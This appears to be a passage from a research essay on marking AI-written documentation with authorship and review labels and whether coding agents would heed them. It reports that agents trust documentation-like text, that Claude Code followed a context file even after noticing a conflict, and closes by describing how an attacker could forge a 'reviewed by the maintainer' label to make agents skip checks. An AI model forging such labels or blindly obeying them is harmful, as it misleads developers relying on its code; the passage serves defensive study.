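0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 2% = 3.8%

Seeing the label raises a reader's estimate from 3.8% to 4%, which will hardly change what anyone does. The absence of a label would be more informative, lowering the estimate to 2%, but only if people reliably marked AI-written text. Experience with the kernel suggests that they don't. In any case, context files in Ghimire and Damian's data had similar shares of missing paths with or without a visible sign of an agent.

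It is useful to know that someone ran the function last week and that the file hasn't changed since, whoever wrote the documentation. Authorship is still worth recording for other reasons, such as finding everything a faulty model wrote or noticing that a docstring and a test have the same author.

### Whether agents would use the marks

A record helps only if it is in the agent's context and the agent uses it. Claude Code strips HTML comments from CLAUDE.md, so putting the record in one won't work. Putting records in the visible text could make the file several times longer, and context files already raise costs. The agent software could instead keep the records in a separate file, run the Git comparison itself, and add a short warning only when a described file has changed.

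It is less certain how much weight a model would give such a warning. Bagmar and Saraf's results suggest that agents trust text that looks like documentation, and in Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code followed the file even after noticing a conflict. An agent may therefore need an instruction such as "If a description is marked unchecked, read the code before relying on it." Context7's reputation ratings help less here because they apply to a whole source rather than a particular statement.

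None of these experiments changed only a document's label while keeping its text the same. That would be easy to do with the refund function. Researchers could give agents the false docstring "rounded to the nearest cent" with no label, with "written by a model, unchecked" or with "reviewed by the maintainer", and count how often the agents open the function before using it. They should also test a true docstring, because an agent that checks the code behind everything marked as machine-written loses the time the documentation was supposed to save.

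The label "reviewed by the maintainer" might be the most dangerous of the three, because an attacker could use it like the false safety comments in *CodePoisonRAG*. If agents learn to skip their own checks when they see a reviewer's name, an attacker could avoid those checks just by adding a name.
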